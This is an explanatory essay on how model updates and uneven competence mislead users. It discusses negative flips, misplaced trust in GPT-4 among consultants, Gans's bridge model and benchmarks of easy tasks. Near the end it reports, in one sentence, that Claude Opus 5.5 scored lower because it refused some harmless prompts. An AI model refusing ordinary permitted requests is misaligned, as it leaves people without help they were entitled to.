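With λ at 1, a mistake on one of those examples counts twice. Raising λ makes the new model more compatible but eventually less accurate. In their tests, the first improvements in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, and later ones reduced it more. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one, but this also pushes it to copy the old model's mistakes.

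A single penalty can't suit every user, because users have learned to trust the old model on different cases. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted the penalty to individual users, which on average gave a better trade-off between compatibility and accuracy, though the benefit varied widely. In medicine, *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) found that the standard way of developing risk models is unlikely to produce very high compatibility. The paper adds that nobody has yet established how its compatibility measure relates to what clinicians learn about a model.

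### Negative flips in language models

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as negative flips divided by all cases, which is 8% in the example above. Other researchers divide negative flips by the cases the old model got right, which gives 10% and equals one minus compatibility.

*MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips (answers that change from right to wrong) in a range of language model updates, and more of them when the gain in accuracy was small. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on a task rose by 6.6 points, but 10.3% of answers were negative flips. Training an add-on for compatibility cut those flips by about 40% and mostly preserved the gain. Another method is to train several new models and average their weights. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by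 Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that this reduced flips as much as combining the predictions of all the models, while requiring only one model to be run.

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a single changed answer between versions may be due to chance. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, therefore asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the chance of a right answer changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

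| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
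| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In every row, answers to some questions became reliably worse, even where the average rose. Everyday use would probably show fewer changes, because Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Some of the losses also affect software more than people, since a misplaced symbol can break a program that reads the answer, but a person would hardly notice it. When the researchers ignored small formatting mistakes, Sol's 3.9-point drop in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points.

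An update can make a model worse at a whole subject. GPT-5.5 scored 68.1% on the medical questions, down from GPT-5.4's 71.3%, and Sol then scored 74.4%, though there were only 57 of these questions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared small open models on 2,000 questions and found that Llama 3.1 was slightly better than Llama 3 overall but worse in physics. Qwen 3 was slightly better than Qwen 2.5 overall but worse in law, although chance could explain the total number of questions on which Qwen got worse. A lawyer who had learned to rely on Qwen 2.5 for certain legal questions could not have known from the average score, or from Llama's results, to check those questions again.

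A newer model can also do much worse on a particular job. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had language models grade how well a passage answers a search query, then compared their grades with people's. With the same instructions, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade 56% to 60% of the time, while its successor, GPT-5 Mini, matched it only 36% to 39% of the time. The negative flip rate was 28%. (The paper describes this as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, but it fits the other figures only as a share of all grades.) Compatibility was therefore only about 0.5. With different instructions, the same update improved agreement with people. Some updates are also less disruptive. Updating Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 flipped only 2.3% of grades.

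These measurements show that errors occur in different places from one release to the next, but they were taken on models without users. Whether people catch the new errors depends on how they react to the update.

### Do users relearn?

One could object that users will notice the new errors and adjust, and that correcting the old model's errors is worth a short period of confusion. The strength of this objection depends on how well users were doing before the update. The table uses the earlier example of an update from 80 to 88 right answers, for users who check only the 20 cases the old model got wrong. The last column assumes that they learn where the new model fails and return to their old catch rate.

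| Catch rate with the old model | Errors left with the old model | After the update, old habits | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 16.0 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

Users who caught fewer than half of the old model's errors are better off with the new model immediately, even if they never relearn. Users who caught 80% let through 4.8 more errors per 100 cases than with the old model until they relearn, and 1.6 fewer afterwards. They therefore need 300 cases after relearning to make up for every 100 they handled with old habits. Users who caught every error can never make up for the ones they let through before relearning, and their only gain is having 12 cases per 100 to check instead of 20.

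Users have to notice that a model has changed before they can relearn how to use it. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to match American Civil War portraits using face recognition software that switched at random between a 2017 version and a much better 2021 one. Asked whether the software had changed since the previous round, people were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. They still did slightly better with the new version, finding 63% of the correct matches on screen instead of 56%, with no significant change in false matches. But they hadn't used either version long enough to form habits that an update could disrupt.

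Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of a photo identification website who knew about the new version and could switch between it and the old one. They preferred the new version for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. The users developed conflicting theories about what each version was good at, so knowing about an update doesn't guarantee that users learn where the new version makes errors.

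People do react to errors they can see. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five confidently wrong answers can lower people's trust over many later interactions. If the errors were confined to one type of question, trust fell for that type. The reply depends on this kind of relearning, but people may then keep rejecting correct answers. But according to research summarised in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, though telling them about the update can help repair trust after a failure.

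Warning users about the specific answers that have become unreliable would help more. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that could trigger such a warning. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a negative flip, a question the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, as riskier than another case. A score of 0.5 is chance. On a multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence scored at least 0.82 among questions the old model had got right. But users don't know which questions those are, and on the full set it scored no more than 0.63. Other signals worked better for programming and harder mathematics, but none worked on everything. Sending the tenth of questions ranked riskiest back to the old model rarely gave a clear gain, because it also lost some of the new model's right answers.

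Relearning also takes time that users may not have. A doctor using the readmission program has to wait weeks to find out whether a patient comes back. Yu and colleagues note that Google released four versions of Gemini Flash, from 3.5 to 3.8, within three and a half months in 2026. Users often can't stay with the old version, because companies withdraw old models and software that depends on them has to switch.

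A developer who measures compatibility before release could choose a smaller but safer improvement. Suppose the alternative to the 88% model gets 84 of 100 cases right and makes no new errors. Users who catch 80% of its errors would miss 3.2 per 100 cases from the first day. With the 88% model, they would miss 8.8 until they relearned when to distrust it, and 2.4 after that. Users who catch only 20% of errors would do better with the 88% model from the first day, missing 11.2 instead of 12.8.

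## GPT-4 and the questions people choose to give it

Someone trying a new language model asks it a few questions and guesses from the answers what else she can trust it with. If she guesses badly, a better model can give her worse results even if it makes no new errors. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) explained how this can happen, then tried to measure it for GPT-4 and seven other models.

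### Who chooses the questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, so every model faces the same ones. In ordinary use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues write the two kinds of performance as

benchmark performance = Σ *p*(*x*) × *t*(*x*, *f*)

performance in use = Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*)

Each sum runs over all possible questions, and *t* is 1 if model *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Question *x* makes up a share *p*(*x*) of the benchmark, which is the same for every model. It makes up a share *h*(*x* | *f*) of the questions people ask model *f*. A new model can therefore change both which questions are answered correctly and which questions people ask.

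Suppose a new model gets everything right that the old one did, and more. It can't score lower than the old one on any benchmark. But if people asked the old model only a question it got right, and ask the new one only a question it gets wrong, performance in use falls from 100% to 0%. Nobody behaves quite like this, but the extreme case proves that being right more often doesn't guarantee better results when people choose the questions.

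Vafa and colleagues also give a more realistic example. One model can do only arithmetic. A better one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the better model solve multivariable problems naturally assumes that it can do all the maths below that level. The table assumes equal numbers of questions of each kind.

| | Arithmetic-only model | Better model |
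|---|---|---|
| Right on a test of all three subjects | 33% | 67% |
| What the user gives it | Arithmetic | All three subjects |
| Right on the questions it gets | 100% | 67% |

The better model does worse in use because the user misjudges which problems it can solve. If she knew, she would keep only the single-variable problems for herself, and the better model would be right on everything she gave it.

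Performance in use doesn't count the questions that users answer themselves. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the user of the better model ends up with 100 wrong answers, while the user of the arithmetic-only model has to solve 200 calculus problems by hand. The better model therefore raises the joint error rate only for users who would get more than half of those problems right. For users who would get fewer than half right, it lowers the error rate even if their trust in it is misplaced.

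### What people infer from one answer

The human generalization function describes how people infer, from seeing a model answer one question, whether it will answer another correctly. To measure it, Vafa and colleagues asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks that cover subjects from law and medicine to logic puzzles.

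For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about how it would do on the other. Learning that a model knew about a TV sitcom, for example, didn't affect what they thought of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's beliefs, and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT could tell which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple formula based only on whether the first answer was right. People's inferences are thus fairly predictable, even if they are wrong.

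BERT's predictions also suggest that people learn more from a model's failures than from its successes. The average predicted chance that someone would change their mind was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People think worse of a model's knowledge of chemistry if it can't name a basic colour, but they don't think better of it if it can.

These inferences would work well if models failed on the same questions as people. In a smaller test on school chemistry and logic puzzles, participants judged answers from both people and models without knowing which were which. They were better at predicting what another person would get right than what a model would. With models, greater confidence was a less reliable sign that the next answer would be correct. Llama-2 70B, for example, kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed on another with almost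 the same wording.

### How GPT-4 went from best to worst

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' performance. Suppose people believe with probability *b* that a model will get a question right. The model gets *b* points if it does and α × (1 − *b*) points if it doesn't, so it scores well when people correctly predict which questions it will get right. The researchers divide the total by the most points the model could have earned, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

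The weight α measures how bad it is to trust a wrong answer compared with missing out on a right one. Someone who gains 1 from each right answer and loses α from each wrong one should use the model only when she thinks its answer has at least an α/(1 + α) chance of being right. That threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The table shows the scores of five of the eight models.

| Threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
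|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds but the worst at 99%. Alpaca 7B, a small and much weaker model, went from worst to best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

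The scores don't fully support that conclusion. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers carry so much weight that the score nearly equals people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means people gave it roughly a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, and Alpaca's 0.392 means they gave it roughly 61%. The reversal depends on this difference of about one percentage point, which the researchers estimated from 500 pairs of questions and reported without a margin of error.

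The score also ignores how many questions a model gets wrong. Suppose a strong model is wrong on 25 questions in 100 and people give it 62% of those, while a weak model is wrong on 65 and people give it 61% of those. People receive about 16 wrong answers from the strong model and about 40 from the weak one, yet the strong model has the lower score. Also, someone who insisted on being 99% sure wouldn't act on a belief of 62%.

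GPT-4 could produce this result even if its failures were no stranger than Alpaca's. When a model is right more often, people see more right answers and become slightly more confident in its answers to all other questions, including those it gets wrong. A better model can mislead people this way, but the scores suggest that the effect was tiny.

The scores also call for caution because the beliefs behind them are estimates based on BERT's predictions, not people's own answers about GPT-4. Each estimate assumes that a person has seen only one answer, while real users see hundreds. GPT-4's scores also fall faster between 90% and 99% than the formula allows, so the published thresholds may be mislabelled. A second measure in the paper's appendix does put GPT-4 last at 99%, again by a small margin. The mathematical argument is sound, but the survey doesn't show that anyone was worse off with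 GPT-4 than with Alpaca.

### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey with newer models, which get far more of these benchmark questions right, but some related experiments suggest that people generalize too broadly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others, and keep expecting this despite evidence against it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people worked with an AI on several tasks. Their experience on one task affected how accurate they expected the AI to be on the next, even when the tasks were unrelated. They also changed their beliefs too little as they saw results, and gave the AI more work when they had a higher opinion of it.

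This seems to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, where an answer to an unrelated question usually changed nothing. But one answer is much weaker evidence than the results of a whole task. A person may sensibly ignore the answer to a single sitcom question and still get the impression, after an hour of good answers, that the AI is clever in general.

A model's performance on one task can also be a poor guide to its performance on a similar-looking one. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) had language models make different predictions from the same set of data, and found that their accuracy varied greatly from one prediction to another. Knowing that a model did well with a particular dataset or subject was not enough to tell whether it would do well on another prediction. How hard a problem is for people is little better as a guide.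 *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that the maths and programming problems that are hard for language models differ systematically from those that are hard for people.

People may not mind strange failures as long as they can see the pattern. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants who saw the AI fail on the simplest diagrams bid an average of 23 cents to use it, while those who saw it fail on the most complex bid 25 cents. That difference could easily be chance, though the researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more.

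Anthis and colleagues suggest separating whether a model's competence boundary is where people expect it from whether people can see it clearly. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people know what to use it for. Their participants saw the diagrams in rough order of difficulty, so the pattern of failures was easy to notice. Newer models' failures on tasks that people find easy are usually much harder to anticipate.

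### Consultants at the "jagged frontier"

The best-known experiment on misplaced trust in GPT-4 took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) call the limit of AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" because two tasks that look equally hard to a professional may fall on opposite sides of it. The term, which means much the same as an uneven competence boundary, comes from their study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which first appeared as a working paper in September 2023.

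The experiment involved 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. Each first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. Good results could help a consultant's bonus and promotion.

About half of the consultants (385) developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more of the steps, worked about 25% faster and got grades about 32% higher. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that consultants who had done poorly on the first task improved by 31% and those who had done well by 11%. Some of that gap would probably have appeared without AI,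 since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time.

The other 373 consultants had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but the notes included details that changed the answer. The researchers had adjusted the task until GPT-4 got it wrong when someone simply pasted in the instructions and the material.

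| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Quality of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Averaged over the two groups with GPT-4, correct answers fell by 19 percentage points, the figure Lijo cites. Yet graders who didn't know the right answer found that consultants with GPT-4 wrote more coherent and persuasive recommendations, even when those recommendations were wrong. A manager reading the wrong ones would therefore have had less reason to suspect a mistake.

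The training seems to have made things worse, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). It taught people how to use GPT-4 better, and they may have taken this as a reason to rely on it more. The trained group also spent the least time on the task.

The 19-point drop shows how much harm GPT-4 can do on a task chosen because it fails there, much like the misleading cases that Morey and colleagues gave to nurses. It doesn't measure how often consultants meet such tasks. If GPT-4 gave the wrong answer to everyone who had it, about two-thirds of them caught the error, a higher rate than the experts managed in *EduPanel*. No one tried the task with a weaker model, so the experiment can't show that GPT-4's quality caused the over-reliance. Still, experienced people working in their own field, with money at stake, didn't reliably notice when they had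 been given a task beyond GPT-4's abilities.

### Gans's bridge

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans tries to work out the value of knowing where that frontier lies. He compares a language model to a bridge. The pylons are questions the model can answer correctly, and the planks are its guesses about the questions in between. The guesses are less reliable where the pylons are farther apart.

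Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. The long spans make up 80% of the distance, so the average span a walker is on, weighted by distance, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A benchmark that tested each span once would make the bridge look safer than it is for the people who cross it.

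This can turn an improvement into a loss. Suppose a walker considers spans of up to 6 metres safe and judges a bridge by its average span. An old bridge with spans of 3 and 12 metres has an average of 7.5, so she stays off it. A new bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres is better everywhere, but its average is 5, so she crosses it and spends most of her walk on spans longer than she considers safe.

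In the mathematical version, questions lie along a line, and the correct answers to two questions tend to differ more the further apart they are. The model's expected squared error at a distance *d* into a gap of length *X* is

error = *d* × (*X* − *d*) / *X*

The error is zero at either end of the gap and largest in the middle. If the questions the model can answer are scattered at random, with an average of λ per unit of length, the average error is 1/(3λ). Doubling λ halves the average error but leaves the gaps equally uneven relative to one another. In Gans's model, this is why surprising failures can persist while benchmark scores rise.

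### What it is worth to know where a model is reliable

Each use of the model in Gans's theory is worth 1 minus the error divided by *q*, where *q* is the largest error at which the model is still worth using. High stakes make *q* small. *R* is *q* divided by the model's average error, so it rises as the model improves and falls as the stakes rise. A user who knows only the average error should use the model for everything if *R* is above 1 and for nothing if it is below 1. A user who can see the error on each question uses the model only where it helps. Gans's formulas give these values per question, compared with not using the model:

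| *R* | User who knows only the average | User who knows where the model is reliable | Share of questions the informed user gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (doesn't use it) | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1 | 0 (breaks even) | 0.34 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 99% |

Knowing where a model is reliable helps most when the model is on the edge of being good enough to use for everything. A model with twice the tolerable error is useless to someone who knows only its average error, but a user who knows where it is reliable can safely give it a third of her questions. Once the model is four times better than it needs to be, knowing this adds almost nothing. The same model can be far better than it needs to be for drafting emails and barely good enough for legal advice.

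A better model never hurts the users in this table, because they all know its true average error. It can hurt someone who relies on a benchmark that tests each gap equally, which makes the average error look half as large as it is. She starts using the model when *R* reaches 0.5 instead of 1. If an upgrade raises *R* from 0.4 to 0.6, she goes from not using the model to losing 0.67 per question. Underestimating a model is less dangerous. In Qi and Wang's theory, it makes the gains from a better AI smaller but doesn't turn them into losses.

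How far this applies to real benchmarks depends on how their makers choose the questions. A benchmark drawn at random from the questions people ask would not have the bias. Gans's users also meet questions at random, whereas the people in the survey by Vafa and colleagues would tend to ask questions they think the model answers well. If they are right about the model, they get better answers than average, but if they are wrong, the answers can be much worse.

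Gans also shows that a developer who wants a good score may improve the wrong things. Suppose a 10-metre stretch has a 2-metre span and an 8-metre span. Adding a pylon anywhere lowers the average span from 5 metres to 3.3, so a benchmark that counts every span equally gives the same score wherever the pylon goes. But the average that walkers experience falls from 6.8 metres to 3.6 if the pylon goes in the middle of the 8-metre span, and only to 6.6 if it goes in the middle of the 2-metre span.

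Users can learn from experience where a model is reliable, but this may take a long time. In the theory, they learn quickly if they use the model for a narrow set of similar tasks and slowly if they use it for everything. Cautious users also stop giving the model tasks it has failed, so they may never discover that a new version can do them. Gans assumes that a new version is never worse at anything. Real updates break some answers that used to be right, so users would have to recheck the tasks they trust as well as the ones they avoid.

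Telling users where a model fails could save them some of this work. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested short descriptions of an AI's behaviour on people who classified items with its help. The descriptions significantly improved people's accuracy in judging reviews and identifying birds, but not in classifying satellite images. Some participants without a description of the bird program still noticed that it usually named the right family of bird but often the wrong species. The consultants' training covered how to use GPT-4 well, but a list of the kinds of tasks it got wrong might have helped them more.

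## Failures on tasks people find easy, from GPT-3 to GPT-6.2

Someone who has seen a model add two 50-digit numbers will probably trust it with a four-digit sum. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) argued in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that such trust was becoming riskier as models improved. Early language models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them for arithmetic. Later models could add very long numbers, so people started using them as calculators, but they could still get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong while answering "3913 + 92 =" correctly.

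In 2022, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted that the mismatch between what is difficult for people and what is difficult for models might shrink over time, according to Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. Zhou and colleagues found no sign of this in models released up to 2023. A Google benchmark from November 2026 can be used to check again.

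### Thirty-two models and five tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, from the small GPT-3 ada (2020) to GPT-4 (2023); Meta's LLaMA; and BLOOM, from an open scientific collaboration. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text. Developers had "shaped up" the others with further training, for example to follow instructions or give answers that people rate highly. Nine of the models came in both raw and shaped-up versions, which helped the researchers separate the effect of this training from the effect of size.

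| Task | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add numbers of 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble words of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another city | How obscure the city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's ratings |
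| Transformations | Edit or reformat information, such as a conference schedule | Length of the text and how much of it has to change |

The researchers surveyed people about how hard the questions seemed, then converted each measure of difficulty to a scale from 0 to 100, where the score is the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18 and a 16-letter anagram scored 97. The researchers gave the models each question in 15 wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers.

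On average, the models made more mistakes on questions that people considered harder, but on most tasks they made mistakes on even the easiest questions. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. On the other tasks, a user who gave GPT-4 only easy questions would still have had to check the answers. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions and showed no clear improvement on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions of any task.

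Shaped-up models were less sensitive to prompt wording than raw ones, but some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty. Some wordings worked well on hard questions and worse on easy ones, so a user who tested a wording on a hard question and then reused it for easy ones could get more errors than she expected.

### From non-answers to wrong answers

The researchers sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which includes refusals, excuses and text that doesn't answer the question. Raw models often gave avoidant answers, while shaped-up models usually gave a plausible answer, right or wrong. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. It rarely increased much as questions got harder, although declining to answer would have helped most on the hard ones. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, said that models "are answering almost everything these days", which means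 more right answers and more wrong ones (Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*).

This affects the catch rate because anyone can see that a non-answer is useless. In the invented figures below, a user notices every non-answer and 70% of wrong answers.

| Per 100 questions | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 30 | 60 |
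| Non-answers | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 35 |
| Catch rate for all failures | 91% | 74% |
| Wrong answers that get through | 6 | 10.5 |

The later model is right twice as often and fails 40 times instead of 70, yet more of its wrong answers get past the user. She has to answer about 30 questions herself instead of 64. If she gets more than 13% of those wrong, she still ends up with fewer total errors using the later model. Replacing non-answers with wrong answers is therefore most dangerous for users who could have done the work well themselves.

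Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. Futurism reports that people misjudged the answers 10% to 40% of the time. That range may include right answers that people rejected, so it shows only roughly how often they caught wrong ones. People rarely accepted wrong answers to easy sums and to many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. Elsewhere, they accepted too many wrong answers for the researchers to call any level of difficulty safe. People could tell which questions were hard but still often accepted wrong answers to them.

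Most of the participants were not experts, and a chemist would presumably catch more errors in chemistry. But many people use chatbots for subjects they don't know well, which puts them in much the same position.

The researchers suspect that developers caused the problem by how they trained the models. Training data increasingly includes difficult material, and fine-tuning has usually penalised answers that hedge. If so, developers could reduce the problem by training models to decline questions beyond their abilities.

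### Was "less reliable" the right description?

The most obvious objection was that the models were old. The computational linguist Pablo Haya pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) that the journal published the paper more than a year after receiving it in June 2023. By then, OpenAI had released o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Haya tried the paper's example questions on o1-preview and saw a significant improvement. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, another outside expert, doubted that many people use language models for anagrams or long sums, which are particularly hard for the models.

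Zhou and colleagues responded with dozens of examples of newer models failing. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The o1 models also sometimes spent more than 100 seconds on a very hard question and then got it wrong instead of declining to answer. These examples, like Haya's informal test, show that such failures still happened, but not how often.

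A second objection is that Zhou and colleagues use "reliable" in an unusual sense. They call a model reliable if its errors follow a pattern that people can understand and work around, so a model that fails every sum is reliable at arithmetic because everyone knows not to use it for that. Most people would call a model reliable if it usually gives the right answer. In that sense, most of the newer models in the study had become more reliable, since they were right more often and less sensitive to wording.

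Counting irrelevant text as avoidance is also generous to the raw models. The shaped-up models more often declined to answer because they lacked the knowledge. The researchers acknowledge this as progress, but it was too rare to make up for the overall fall in avoidance. For the user, however, irrelevant text works almost as well as an honest refusal, since she can see from either that she needs to look elsewhere.

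### Humanity's First Exam

Google launched a benchmark of easy questions on 24 November 2026, announced in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026). The benchmark has 544 prompts, more than half of which include an image. One task is to look at a picture of a group of coffee mugs and count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

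In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) began with social media posts about absurd mistakes by new models, then wrote their own prompts to test the same kinds of skill. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted prompts that people could solve without special knowledge and that it would be shocking for a model to fail. For each prompt, they wrote variants that tested the same skill with different details, and these also had to make at least one model fail.

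Four people then tried each original prompt using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The researchers dropped prompts that fewer than three of the four people solved, along with others that were ambiguous or had faulty answers. That left 136 families, each with one original prompt and three variants.

The researchers chose prompts that models had failed, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Error rates on ordinary easy questions are probably much lower. This selection also makes any older models used to choose the prompts look worse, but 16 of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts.

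### One right answer or sixteen

Each model answered every prompt six times. The usual score is single-try accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. If a model gets a prompt right *c* times out of six, the chance that four answers picked from those six are all right is

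C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things from *n*. This gives 100% if all six answers are right, 33% for five, 7% for four and zero for three or fewer. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the family's score, so a single wrong answer out of 24 cuts it from 100% to 33%.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% when all 16 tries had to be correct. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. The gap between them grows from 6.6 points to 29.4, mostly because small error rates add up over many attempts, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. The wider gap doesn't mean Opus 5.5 has an extra flaw that single-try accuracy misses.

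The two scores together show how a model's errors are distributed. GPT-6.2 Astra is 97.8% accurate, so if its errors were spread at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It does much better because it fails about 2% of the prompts nearly every time and almost never fails the rest. Users can learn such consistent failures more easily, as Bansal and colleagues found, but they would still have to work out what the failed prompts have in common. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-answer test came from prompts that a model failed every time, and the other half from prompts it failed only sometimes.

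Single-try accuracy is the relevant score for someone who asks one question. The 16-answer score is more useful to someone who wants to stop checking a certain kind of task, or to a company whose software sends the model the same kind of request all day. A model that looks excellent in one test can also be too inconsistent to use. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) ran 12 models three times each and found that several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed at least one run completely. Complete failures are easy to notice, though, so they waste users' time more than they put users at risk.

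### Newer models fail less

The table compares older and newer models from the same product lines, each run at the highest level of reasoning effort tested. A prompt qualified only if certain models failed on it, and none of those models is in the table. However, answers from some of the evaluated models influenced which prompts the researchers later removed.

| Models | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
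|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6.2 Sol | 87.2% → 97.3% | 54.2% → 86.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra | 96.8% → 97.8% | 83.4% → 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 → Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.3% → 91.2% | 47.3% → 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 → Claude Fable 5.2 | 85.7% → 93.4% | 49.7% → 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash → Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.8% → 87.1% | 44.7% → 56.8% |

The newer model did better on both measures in every pair. Models have therefore become more reliable on easy tasks as they have become more capable, at least if "reliable" means consistently right. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers improve performance on hard problems but not on easy ones, which is roughly what Zhou and colleagues saw between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

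There are some exceptions. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored higher than its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because Opus refused some harmless prompts. Results also depend on reasoning effort. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right 74.3% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the older GPT-6 Astra. The margins of error overlap, but a company that uses the low setting to save money can't assume that the newer model will make fewer mistakes.

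The best models also made fewer mistakes than individual people. People got 90.8% of the original prompts right, even though the researchers had removed those that people found hardest. Twelve of the 18 models beat that figure on a single try across the whole benchmark. Nobody tested how often a person would get 16 answers in a row right, but if people's errors were random, someone with 90.8% accuracy would do so about 21% of the time. A person who checks GPT-6.2 Astra by redoing the task will therefore sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, as the recruiters did when they overruled a perfect algorithm.

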